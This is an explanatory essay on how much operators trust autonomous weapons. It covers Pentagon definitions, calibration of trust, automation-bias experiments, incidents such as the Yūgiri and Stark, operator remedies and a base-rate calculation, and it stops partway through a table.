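# Misplaced trust in autonomous weapons: unintended engagements and the loss of human accountability

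## Autonomous weapons and what it means to trust one

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further action by a human. The idea is more than a century old. In 1916, the American inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. built a light-chasing "electric dog" and promised that the same principle would steer boats and torpedoes to their targets. By the 1980s, the United States had fielded two defensive systems that can detect and fire at an incoming threat faster than any person: the Army's Patriot missile battery and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a radar-directed gun on warships. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both formerly worked on these questions at the Pentagon, recount this history in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) because few people realise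 how much autonomy armed forces already use.

Anyone who operates, commands or buys an autonomous weapon has to decide how far to rely on it, usually without being able to check what it is doing as it happens. Relying on it too much can kill people whom nobody meant to attack, while relying on it too little can leave a ship or a city undefended when the weapon would have worked. In either case, someone may later have to explain the decision, and the explanation depends on which parts of the attack a person controlled.

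### The steps of an engagement

An engagement, the military term for a single attack on a target, has six steps. A sensor detects an object, and the system tracks it to measure its position, speed and course. A person or a computer then identifies the object, concluding, for example, that it is a hostile missile and not an airliner. A person or a computer decides to attack, the weapon fires, and an assessment of the result determines whether to fire again. Most problems with trust arise at the third step, because identification is an inference from the earlier measurements and can be wrong even when every sensor works perfectly.

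The usual way to sort weapons is by what the human does in this sequence. Most writers start from the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although machines may find, track and rank them. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself. The directive treats a supervised weapon as a type of autonomous weapon that selects and engages targets itself but that an operator can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur."

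Three weapons in service show the difference. The Javelin is an American anti-tank missile that a soldier fires from the shoulder. The Phalanx is the US Navy's close-in gun. The Harpy is an Israeli drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it.

| Step | Javelin (semi-autonomous) | Phalanx in automatic mode (supervised) | Harpy (fully autonomous) |
|---|---|---|---|
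| Detect | Gunner finds a vehicle through the sight | Search radar | Seeker picks up a radar signal |
| Track | Gunner locks the seeker on; the missile keeps the lock in flight | Tracking radar | Seeker follows the signal |
| Identify | Gunner | Computer tests speed and course against preset limits | Computer compares the signal with a stored list |
| Decide | Gunner | Computer, unless the crew orders it to hold fire | Computer |
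| Fire | Gunner launches; the missile steers itself | Gun fires by itself | Drone dives and explodes |
| Assess | Gunner watches the impact | Radar and computer, with the crew watching | Nobody, unless another sensor is looking |

People also act in the right-hand column, but earlier. A Harpy crew chooses the area, the kinds of radar to look for and when to launch. After that, they depend on a forecast that any radar of those kinds transmitting in that area during the flight will be one they want to destroy.

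The distinction between the first type and the other two depends on what "select" means in the directive. An operator may select a single target or a specific group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a specific group. A missile sent against the column on the ridge is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same missile sent to look for any tank of that model is autonomous. The directive also classes as semi-autonomous "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, provided that crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Such a missile does not distinguish the right target from the wrong one. Hitting the right one depends on the crew's timing and aim, so anyone who trusts the missile to discriminate has misunderstood it.

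A weapon can also change type when an operator changes its mode. In manual mode, the Phalanx recommends a target and waits for the operator to fire. This is one reason Horowitz and Kahn think it is better to ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous at all. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes the Pentagon as pushing AI into its weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definitions given here are those of January 2023, and the official wording may change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops.

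Software that proposes targets without firing at them is hard to place in this scheme. The Council on Foreign Relations paper does not class these targeting decision-support systems as weapons, because they belong to an earlier stage, in which commanders choose what to strike before any operator takes up a weapon. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from CSIS, another Washington research institute, would count the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The dispute matters to regulators because it determines which rules apply. It matters less for the study of trust, because an officer who approves a target from a list and a sailor who leaves a gun in automatic mode have both let a machine's identification replace their own.

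### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, trusting a machine can mean either how people feel about it or what they do with it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on psychology, sociology and engineering, separates the two as trust and reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching the automation on, accepting its output or leaving it alone. To connect them, Lee and See use a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become actions if circumstances allow.

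Reliance alone is weak evidence of trust, because it often depends on circumstances too. Operators may trust a system and still not use it because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a warship's crew might have little faith in its gun but leave it in automatic mode because no human could react to a missile in time. Workload, confidence in one's own skill and awareness of the situation also affect reliance.

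This makes trust hard to measure. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, a study of American military research, list the methods in use: brain and facial recordings, questionnaires, and behavioural measures such as whether a person takes the system's advice. The behavioural measures really measure reliance. They are also the evidence an investigator is most likely to have after an accident, when the logs show which mode the crew chose but nobody recorded what they thought of it. The study also found that few US military programmes on autonomy or AI study trust directly. Most try to "build trust into the system" through features such as transparency and robustness, which improve the machine but do not ensure that its users will judge it correctly.

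Judging an autonomous weapon correctly involves more than deciding how much to trust it. Lee and See offer three measures of how well trust matches the thing being trusted.

Calibration is the match between trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and it tends to lead to too much reliance. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of that capability, and it tends to lead to too little.

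Resolution is how precisely a person's trust varies with a system's capability. Suppose that a gun's computer tells missiles from aircraft correctly 99 times in 100 on the open ocean and 81 times in 100 near a busy airfield, and that it meets equal numbers of objects in both places. A crew that expects it to be right 90 times in 100 everywhere is correct on average, but trusts the gun too little at sea and too much near the airfield, because the crew's trust doesn't change with the 18-point difference in capability. An overall reliability figure from a manufacturer or a test range, even an accurate one, encourages this mistake.

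Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system and a particular moment. Functional specificity means judging each task or mode separately. A crew may have good reason to trust the Phalanx to track a fast object but no reason to trust it to recognise a friendly one. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as conditions change, so that it drops when jamming starts or civilian traffic enters the area and recovers afterwards.

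On this account overtrust is a mismatch, and a trusting person is not necessarily prone to it. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while those who scored low caught only 18.7 per cent. The automation's reliability was constant in that test, so the result may not carry over to a battlefield where reliability changes by the hour. Still, it is evidence against choosing sceptical operators as a remedy for overtrust.

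### Misuse and disuse

The standard names for the two errors of reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) review of how people work with automation. Misuse is overreliance, as when operators stop monitoring properly or let the machine's output bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley say that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the real danger is. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who must work with it, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine doesn't. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, and the people responsible for it may have made their decisions years before the attack and far from where it happens.

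In June 1996, during an exercise with the US Navy in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* used its Phalanx to fire at a target towed by an American A-6 attack aircraft, but shot down the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered fire before the A-6 was clear of the gun's engagement zone. This is misuse as Lee and See describe it, in which people unwittingly break an assumption on which the automation depends. The Phalanx engages whatever meets its criteria and cannot distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones, so somebody has to keep friendly aircraft out of its engagement zone.

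Nine years earlier, in May 1987, two Exocet missiles from an Iraqi aircraft had struck the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx, a gun designed to shoot down such missiles, was in standby mode throughout. This was disuse, but it is harder to say whether it was also undertrust, because the crew did not realize in time that they were under attack and might have left the gun in standby even if they had trusted it completely.

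Both errors occur beyond these two ships. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the finding that operators often under-use some automated aids and rely too heavily on others. Correcting one error can encourage the other, because crews warned about a weapon's mistakes may switch it off and crews told of its good record may stop watching it.

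### Attacks that nobody intended

Directive 3000.09 defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent permit. The word "intend" is ambiguous here. An operator who approves a strike on a blip, believing it is a missile, intends to destroy that blip. If the blip is an allied aircraft, the engagement is still unintended on any sensible reading, because what counts is what the operator meant to hit. Deliberate human approval therefore does not rule out an unintended engagement.

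Three different events can lead to an unintended engagement. The first is a malfunction, in which part of the weapon does not work as its makers intended, such as when a sensor breaks or a coding error sends a missile off course. In the second, the weapon correctly carries out a wrong instruction, as the *Yūgiri*'s gun did. In the third, a person accepts a wrong identification. For example, the software labels an airliner as a bomber, and the operator has the chance to object but does not. One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

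In public debate, people tend to describe all three as "the machine failed", and the Department of Defense's definition of "failure" is broad enough to allow this. The directive lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction alongside malfunctions, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Such a broad category makes sense for an engineer who wants to reduce accidents from every cause, but it is nearly useless for working out who should answer for a death. Responsibility for a broken part may lie with the maker or the maintainer, for a bad order with whoever gave it, and for a label that nobody challenged with the operator, the trainer and the designer of the screen together.

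An unintended engagement does not by itself prove that the crew trusted the weapon too much. A weapon that works 99 times in 100 will still fail about once in 100 uses, even if the crew trusts it exactly as much as it deserves. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, not as eliminating them. Some wrong attacks are therefore foreseen from the start, and a commander who fields the weapon accepts that risk on other people's behalf.

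International humanitarian law (IHL) limits the risks that a commander may accept. Its basic duties for attacks appear in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military. These duties bind people and the states they serve, and a weapon cannot fulfil them. If a commander relied on a computer to identify the target, whether the commander did everything feasible to verify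 it depends on how reliable the computer is in those conditions and on what the commander had reason to know about its reliability.

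## How operators come to trust a weapon too much or too little

Crews usually learn how reliable a weapon is from watching it work, from other crews and from their service's training, and any of these can leave them trusting it too much or too little. They seldom learn it from a test report. Too much trust leads to two kinds of mistake, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls errors of commission and omission. An operator makes an error of commission by following a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Complacency, which means checking a machine less than its reliability justifies, often contributes to both.

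### Trust that grows while nothing goes wrong

Every success gives an operator a reason to check less the next time, because checking takes attention and has so far found nothing wrong. *The Development of Overtrust*, published in 2021, describes an experiment in which 110 people imagined going on a four-week safari and leaving their cat at home with a feeding robot. Each day, they chose between an exciting excursion and a dull trip to a place where they could check that the cat had eaten. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, then failed on three consecutive days. As the successes mounted, trust rose quickly and people checked less often. Their own experience of the robot mattered more than either a demonstration of its skill or other people's reports about it. An imagined scenario about a pet is weak evidence of how people would act when they might misidentify an aircraft, but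 a weapon crew faces the same daily choice, in which checking takes certain effort now for an uncertain benefit later.

People can trust a system too much even when they know its limits. In 2016 Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tried out the company's Autopilot, which needs an attentive driver, and wrote that he had missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He added that this was not a recommended use. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite his account alongside US road-safety regulators' conclusion that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

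A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a weapon misidentifies one object in 50, it has a better than even chance of making no mistakes in 30 exercises with one object each, and its crew would then have no way to tell it from a perfect weapon.

Improving the machine does not solve this, because people check a better machine less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a computer mislabels 10 objects in 100 and its operator catches five of the errors. An upgrade cuts the errors to two in 100, but the operator, now more relaxed, catches only one in ten of them. The upgrade is still worth having, because about two errors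 in every 100 objects get through instead of five. But the operator now catches only one error in every 500 objects, down from five in every 100, so a commander who still counts on the operator as a second safeguard has almost none.

### Watching for rare events and taking over when they come

An air-defence operator may watch a screen for months without seeing a real attack. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts late in their watches. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Within half an hour they were missing more of the jumps. Someone supervising a weapon in automatic mode has a similar but harder task, because they must notice when the computer is wrong about a target, and the screen may show no sign of the error.

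An operator who notices the error then has to take over. "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a short paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, another British psychologist, explains why this goes badly. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft, but people still cite it in debates about weapons. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, yet leave that same operator to do whatever they could not automate. This includes recognising that the automation has failed and doing its job by hand. Both tasks take skill that operators need practice to maintain, and the automation has taken that practice away. The operator also has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than the routine work did.

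Bainbridge saw a further difficulty in asking a person to check a computer's decisions. If the computer has the job because it can weigh more data in less time, nobody can verify its answer by working through the same data as quickly. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training, a problem for anyone who buys automation to save on staff.

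Airline pilots provide some evidence on which skills fade. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator without its automation. The pilots' hand-eye flying skills had held up fairly well despite little practice, but they had more trouble with tasks that required thought, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The second finding is discouraging for weapon crews, because deciding whether a radar track is an airliner or a bomber also requires thought.

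Switching off a weapon's targeting computer may not restore the operator's independent judgement. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), volunteers sorted patterns with advice from an AI that made a consistent error, then sorted more without the advice. In the third of three experiments, participants made no fewer errors once the advice stopped, and they extended the AI's bias to ambiguous patterns. They may have learned the AI's rule as their own. An operator who had learned a targeting computer's mistakes in this way would repeat them in manual mode.

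Some ethicists expect moral judgement to decay in the same way. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe this fear of "moral deskilling" in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* The fear rests on the Aristotelian idea that ethical decision-making is a skill that needs exercise. The idea is plausible, but testing it on soldiers would take a study lasting years.

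### Accepting the machine's answer

Operators can defer to a computer within seconds, whereas complacency and skill loss develop over months. In the early 2000s, Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, studied how operators redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When an urgent new target appears, somebody must quickly decide which missile to divert, and software can recommend one. Cummings warned in 2004 that people tend to disregard evidence against a computer's solution, or not to look for any, especially under time pressure. Her paper drew heavily on aviation research, and software was much simpler then. Later experiments that measured how often people defer to a computer have produced very different results.

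Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found the most deference to a machine. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a randomly generated opinion, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

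When the robot disagreed, the 135 laboratory participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and the 423 online participants did so 67.3 per cent of the time. In the laboratory, first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. Participants also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot happened to agree with them, although its agreement carried no information.

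The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid robot and 65.1 per cent of those with a plain machine that displayed text. An ordinary console could probably have much the same effect.

Switching may have been reasonable. The images had vanished, so participants could not check them again, and nobody told them how often the robot was right. Those who switched had been only about 50 per cent confident in their first answer. The online group also rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Anyone who believed the robot was better had good reason to switch, but that belief was mistaken, and they held it even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

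In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave participants more information to base their answers on. They showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked whether each plane was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received a suggestion that was randomly right or wrong and could change their answer. The suggestion came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the instructions described its source as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing.

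How often people changed their answers on an AI's advice depended on their background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent as background increased, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. People's confidence in their own ability also affected how often they switched. Those who got every practice round wrong switched on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

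The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it looks, because switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The low rate of switching among people who know AI best could mean that they judge its advice better, or only that they are reluctant to take it. Another result favours better judgement, since among people who had done badly in practice, the accuracy of decisions about the advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. But the most knowledgeable group was very small, and only 25 of some 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

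In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz repeated the experiment with Laura Resnick Samotin on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following an AI's wrong advice, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians. These estimates were adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while civilians hardly distinguished between them (11.7 against 11.4 per cent). The cadets' reliance therefore varied with the evidence of what the adviser could do, which Lee and See call good resolution.

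Military education may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove it. The civilians came from several countries and took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI errors a common experience, but the cadets took it three years later.

Dobos and colleagues found no deference. They showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera. The cadets controlled a simulated remote weapon and had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a detectable difference to whether the cadets shot correctly. A group of 81 is too small to rule out a modest effect, but Dobos and colleagues sensibly suggest that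 the cadets could see the object for themselves and relied on what they saw.

These studies are risky to rank because their participants and tasks differ, but they suggest that people defer most when they have no evidence of their own. This is worrying for air defence, where a radar operator often sees only a symbol that the computer has already drawn and classified. A soldier watching video of a man with a camera can reject the label "rifle", but the radar operator is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants after the pictures had disappeared.

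### Firing unless someone objects

The effect of an operator's deference to the computer depends on what the weapon does if the operator does nothing. An operator who hesitates prevents the attack under a consent rule, as with the Phalanx in manual mode, but allows it under a veto rule, as in automatic mode. An operator who needs eight seconds to assess a target can't make an informed veto if the computer allows only five.

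A veto rule also gives an operator more reason to fear wrongly stopping a weapon than letting it fire at the wrong target. Stopping the weapon is an action the operator will have to explain, whereas letting it fire only means leaving the system alone. Psychologists have consistently found that people attach less blame to harmful inaction than to equally harmful action, as Kahn and colleagues note. Dobos and colleagues describe a related temptation, moral buffering, in which people hand a decision to a machine, often unconsciously, to protect themselves from guilt if it goes wrong.

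Operators seldom choose the rules they work under. Horowitz and Kahn blame the fatal Patriot accidents of 2003 partly on an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. If standing procedures tell crews to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the error is the fault of the commanders who wrote them, and testing individual operators for automation bias will not reveal it. A rule that lets the weapon fire unless the operator vetoes it is not always a mistake, since an incoming missile may leave no time to get the operator's consent.

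### Trust lost to errors and false alarms

People often forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than their own. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), participants chose whether to stake a reward on a statistical model's forecasts or on human ones. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. This reluctance is called algorithm aversion. A crew that sees its weapon lock on to a friendly helicopter may react in the same way. Sometimes that reaction is justified, because one serious error can reveal a fault that did not show in hundreds of successful uses. But the crew trusts the weapon too little if it also stops relying on the weapon for tasks that the fault does not affect.

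False alarms wear trust down more slowly. James Bliss and colleagues (1995) found that about nine in ten participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If a quarter of the alarms were real, they responded to about a quarter of them. An operator who does this and cannot tell true alarms from false ones will ignore about three-quarters of the real attacks.

Distrust can also sustain itself. A crew that leaves a weapon in standby doesn't see it succeed and so has little reason to change its mind, even after engineers have fixed the fault.

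The largest experimental study of military personnel found that they were averse to relying on a targeting system even when they had not seen it fail. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface of a real decision-support system for military targeting. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but warns against relying too much on a single study.

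This seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine proposes, but it does not show how well they judge the proposals. Someone who approves fewer strikes on a machine's recommendation may be rejecting good recommendations along with bad ones, and may still approve too many of the bad ones. Approving target after target from a machine-made list in wartime may also reduce the caution that people show in an experiment.

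The West Point study is poor evidence that cadets undertrusted the machine. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. But these are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of them, so the cadets must have kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten trials with correct advice. Since they had got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, in most of those trials their first answer probably already matched the AI's advice, and they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

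In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 American officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about what makes them trust AI-enabled military technology. He described the results in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Each officer rated nine descriptions of a technology whose features varied at random, which let Lushenko measure how much each feature affected trust. Trust was higher when the technology was not lethal, when humans supervised it and when it rarely misidentified targets. It fell sharply for autonomous systems used in strikes. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent precision from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable".

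In November 2023 Lushenko put similar questions to nearly 500 cadets training as officers at universities across the United States. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept false identifications, particularly if the system contributed most to the mission's success. The senior officers were a convenience sample and do not represent the US military. The questions measured trust rather than reliance, and an officer who demands 95 per cent precision in a questionnaire might accept much less under attack. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) extends the research to strategic-level decisions, again with officers from the two war colleges.

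### How far volunteers can stand in for crews

In Horowitz and Kahn's follow-up study at West Point, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education, so percentages from lay volunteers are a poor guide to those for soldiers. This undermines their defense of using the general public, which is that identifying aircraft with a decision aid is a job for relatively junior personnel and that ordinary people have no reason to do it differently.

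The West Point cadets also differ from experienced crews in that they have not spent a year watching the same weapon succeed, the experience most likely to make operators complacent. Training may protect a crew from random advice from an unfamiliar source, while long familiarity with one system may make the crew more vulnerable to that system's rare mistakes. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the experiment, which is long enough to detect only the protective effect of training.

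*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to a working relationship. For three months, 62 US cadets did command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice, and the adviser recommended minimising total deaths. About 48 per cent moved towards that recommendation, with almost no difference between robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended sparing civilians instead, 28 of the 30 who had moved changed their answers again. Months of working together had not made the robot more persuasive than a person, but the dilemma was about moral priorities, on which people have their own views. Cadets who are sceptical of a robot's moral advice may still trust it to identify a blip as a missile.

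The machines in these experiments offered only a label, a recommendation or a few set phrases. A language model can also give reasons, answer objections and sound equally fluent whether it is right or wrong, so people may defer to it more or less often than they did to these machines.

### Remedies aimed at the operator

One remedy is to show operators a confidence level for each of the machine's judgements, so that they do not have to apply an overall reliability figure to every case. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who flew simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a confidence level that was updated as conditions changed. The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that was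 not working. This is encouraging because the pilots were doing a version of their own job.

But the display only helps if the machine's confidence is well founded. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, describing an AI as extensively tested made people more likely to switch to its answer, even though its advice was right or wrong at random. Unfounded claims of reliability therefore persuade operators too. A classifier may also assign high confidence to a wrong answer when it encounters an object its designers never considered.

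In *Black Box Warfare*, giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap between their willingness to act on human and on machine intelligence. Schneier on Security quotes the researchers' view that such explanations promote "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations. They correct undertrust if the recommendations are good, but could help to get a wrongful strike approved if the recommendations are bad.

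Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) measured that danger in civilian tasks, including judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and person and machine together performed no better than when the AI's confidence was simply displayed. An explanation can persuade people without helping them detect errors. Kahn and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or confusing explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Designs that made users verify the output independently worked best. For a weapon, that favours showing the operator the raw radar track or the original image over a written explanation of the computer's conclusion.

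Many proposals would require operators to commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants did this, and most still changed their answer when the robot gave a different one. Committing first lets people compare their judgement with the machine's, but it doesn't help them decide which is right if the evidence is no longer available. The first judgement may still be useful to an investigator as a record of what the operator thought before seeing the machine's answer.

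Stronger versions make people wait for the advice or ask for it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several of these "cognitive forcing" designs on people choosing healthy meals with an AI's help. The designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying the approach on life-or-death decisions. It would suit an officer reviewing a planned strike much better than a gun crew with seconds to respond. Any service that adopted it would also have to stop busy staff from bypassing it.

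Warnings are easier to add but also easier to ignore. In 2016, the driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot had disregarded several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and other controls, and by April 2024 regulators had opened a new investigation that covered the update. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards to make sure users understand what a system can and cannot do.

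Training that includes machine failures has better evidence, though from a small study. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) taught 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some experienced rare failures of the aid during training, while the others were only told that it could fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses significantly more thoroughly. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it, and the benefit may fade after months of faultless operation, so crews would need to repeat the training. Drills should also include cases in which the machine is right and the crew's first impression is wrong, so that crews do not learn to trust the machine too little.

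## How misplaced reliance turns into a wrong attack: base rates, untested conditions and speed

A crew that accepts a computer's identification without checking it will attack the wrong object whenever the computer is wrong. How often that happens depends on the computer, what else is in the sky, how many engagements the weapon is used in and how quickly someone can stop it. People who know only the computer's accuracy can badly misjudge the danger, even if the figure is correct.

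### How often a hostile label is right

An air-defence radar follows many objects at once and keeps a record of each, called a track. Suppose a computer labels some of these tracks hostile. To judge how far to trust a hostile label, a crew needs the base rate b, which is the share of all tracks that really are hostile. It also needs the computer's detection rate s, the share of hostile tracks that get a hostile label, and its false-alarm rate f, the share of harmless tracks that get one.

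Among N tracks, bN are hostile, and the computer correctly labels sbN of them. The remaining (1 − b)N are harmless, and it mislabels f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct hostile labels by all the hostile labels gives the probability that a track with a hostile label really is hostile. Statisticians call this the positive predictive value, or PPV. N cancels out, which leaves:

PPV = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

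For example, a computer might correctly label 95 per cent of hostile tracks and mislabel 2 per cent of harmless ones as hostile. In a mass attack where 500 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, it labels 475 of them correctly and mislabels 10 of the 500 harmless tracks, so about 98 per cent of its hostile labels are right. On a quiet day when only 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, it catches 9.5 of them on average and mislabels 19.8 of the 990 harmless ones. Only about 32 per cent of its hostile labels are then right, even though its detection and false-alarm rates haven't changed.

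The label is equally strong evidence on both days because it multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by the same factor, s/f, which is 47.5 here. In the mass attack, the odds rise from 1:1 to 47.5:1, but on the quiet day they rise from 1:99 to only about 1:2.

Trust gained during a heavy attack therefore misleads a crew once the attack is over. If 98 of 100 labels were right on one night, the crew has good evidence about that night but poor evidence about the following week, when the raids have stopped and the airliners have come back. A crew can just as easily make the opposite mistake after months of false alarms, when it might dismiss the labels on the first night of a real raid even though nearly all of them are correct.

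A better computer helps much only if it gives fewer false alarms. Perfect detection alone would raise the quiet-day PPV to only about 34 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.05 per cent, one-fortieth of what it was.

Real crews know more than this calculation assumes. Hostile objects are common among fast, low tracks coming from an enemy coast and rare among tracks climbing steadily along an airline route. The right base rate is the rate among tracks like the one on the screen, and it can be hard to estimate in the first hours of a war.

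### What a human check adds

A person who reviews each hostile label before the weapon fires can raise the PPV a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose a critical reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the correct labels, while a deferential reviewer rejects 10 per cent of the false alarms and none of the correct labels. The results for the quiet day are averages.

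| Review on the quiet day | Real threats attacked | Harmless objects attacked | Share of attacks that are on real threats |
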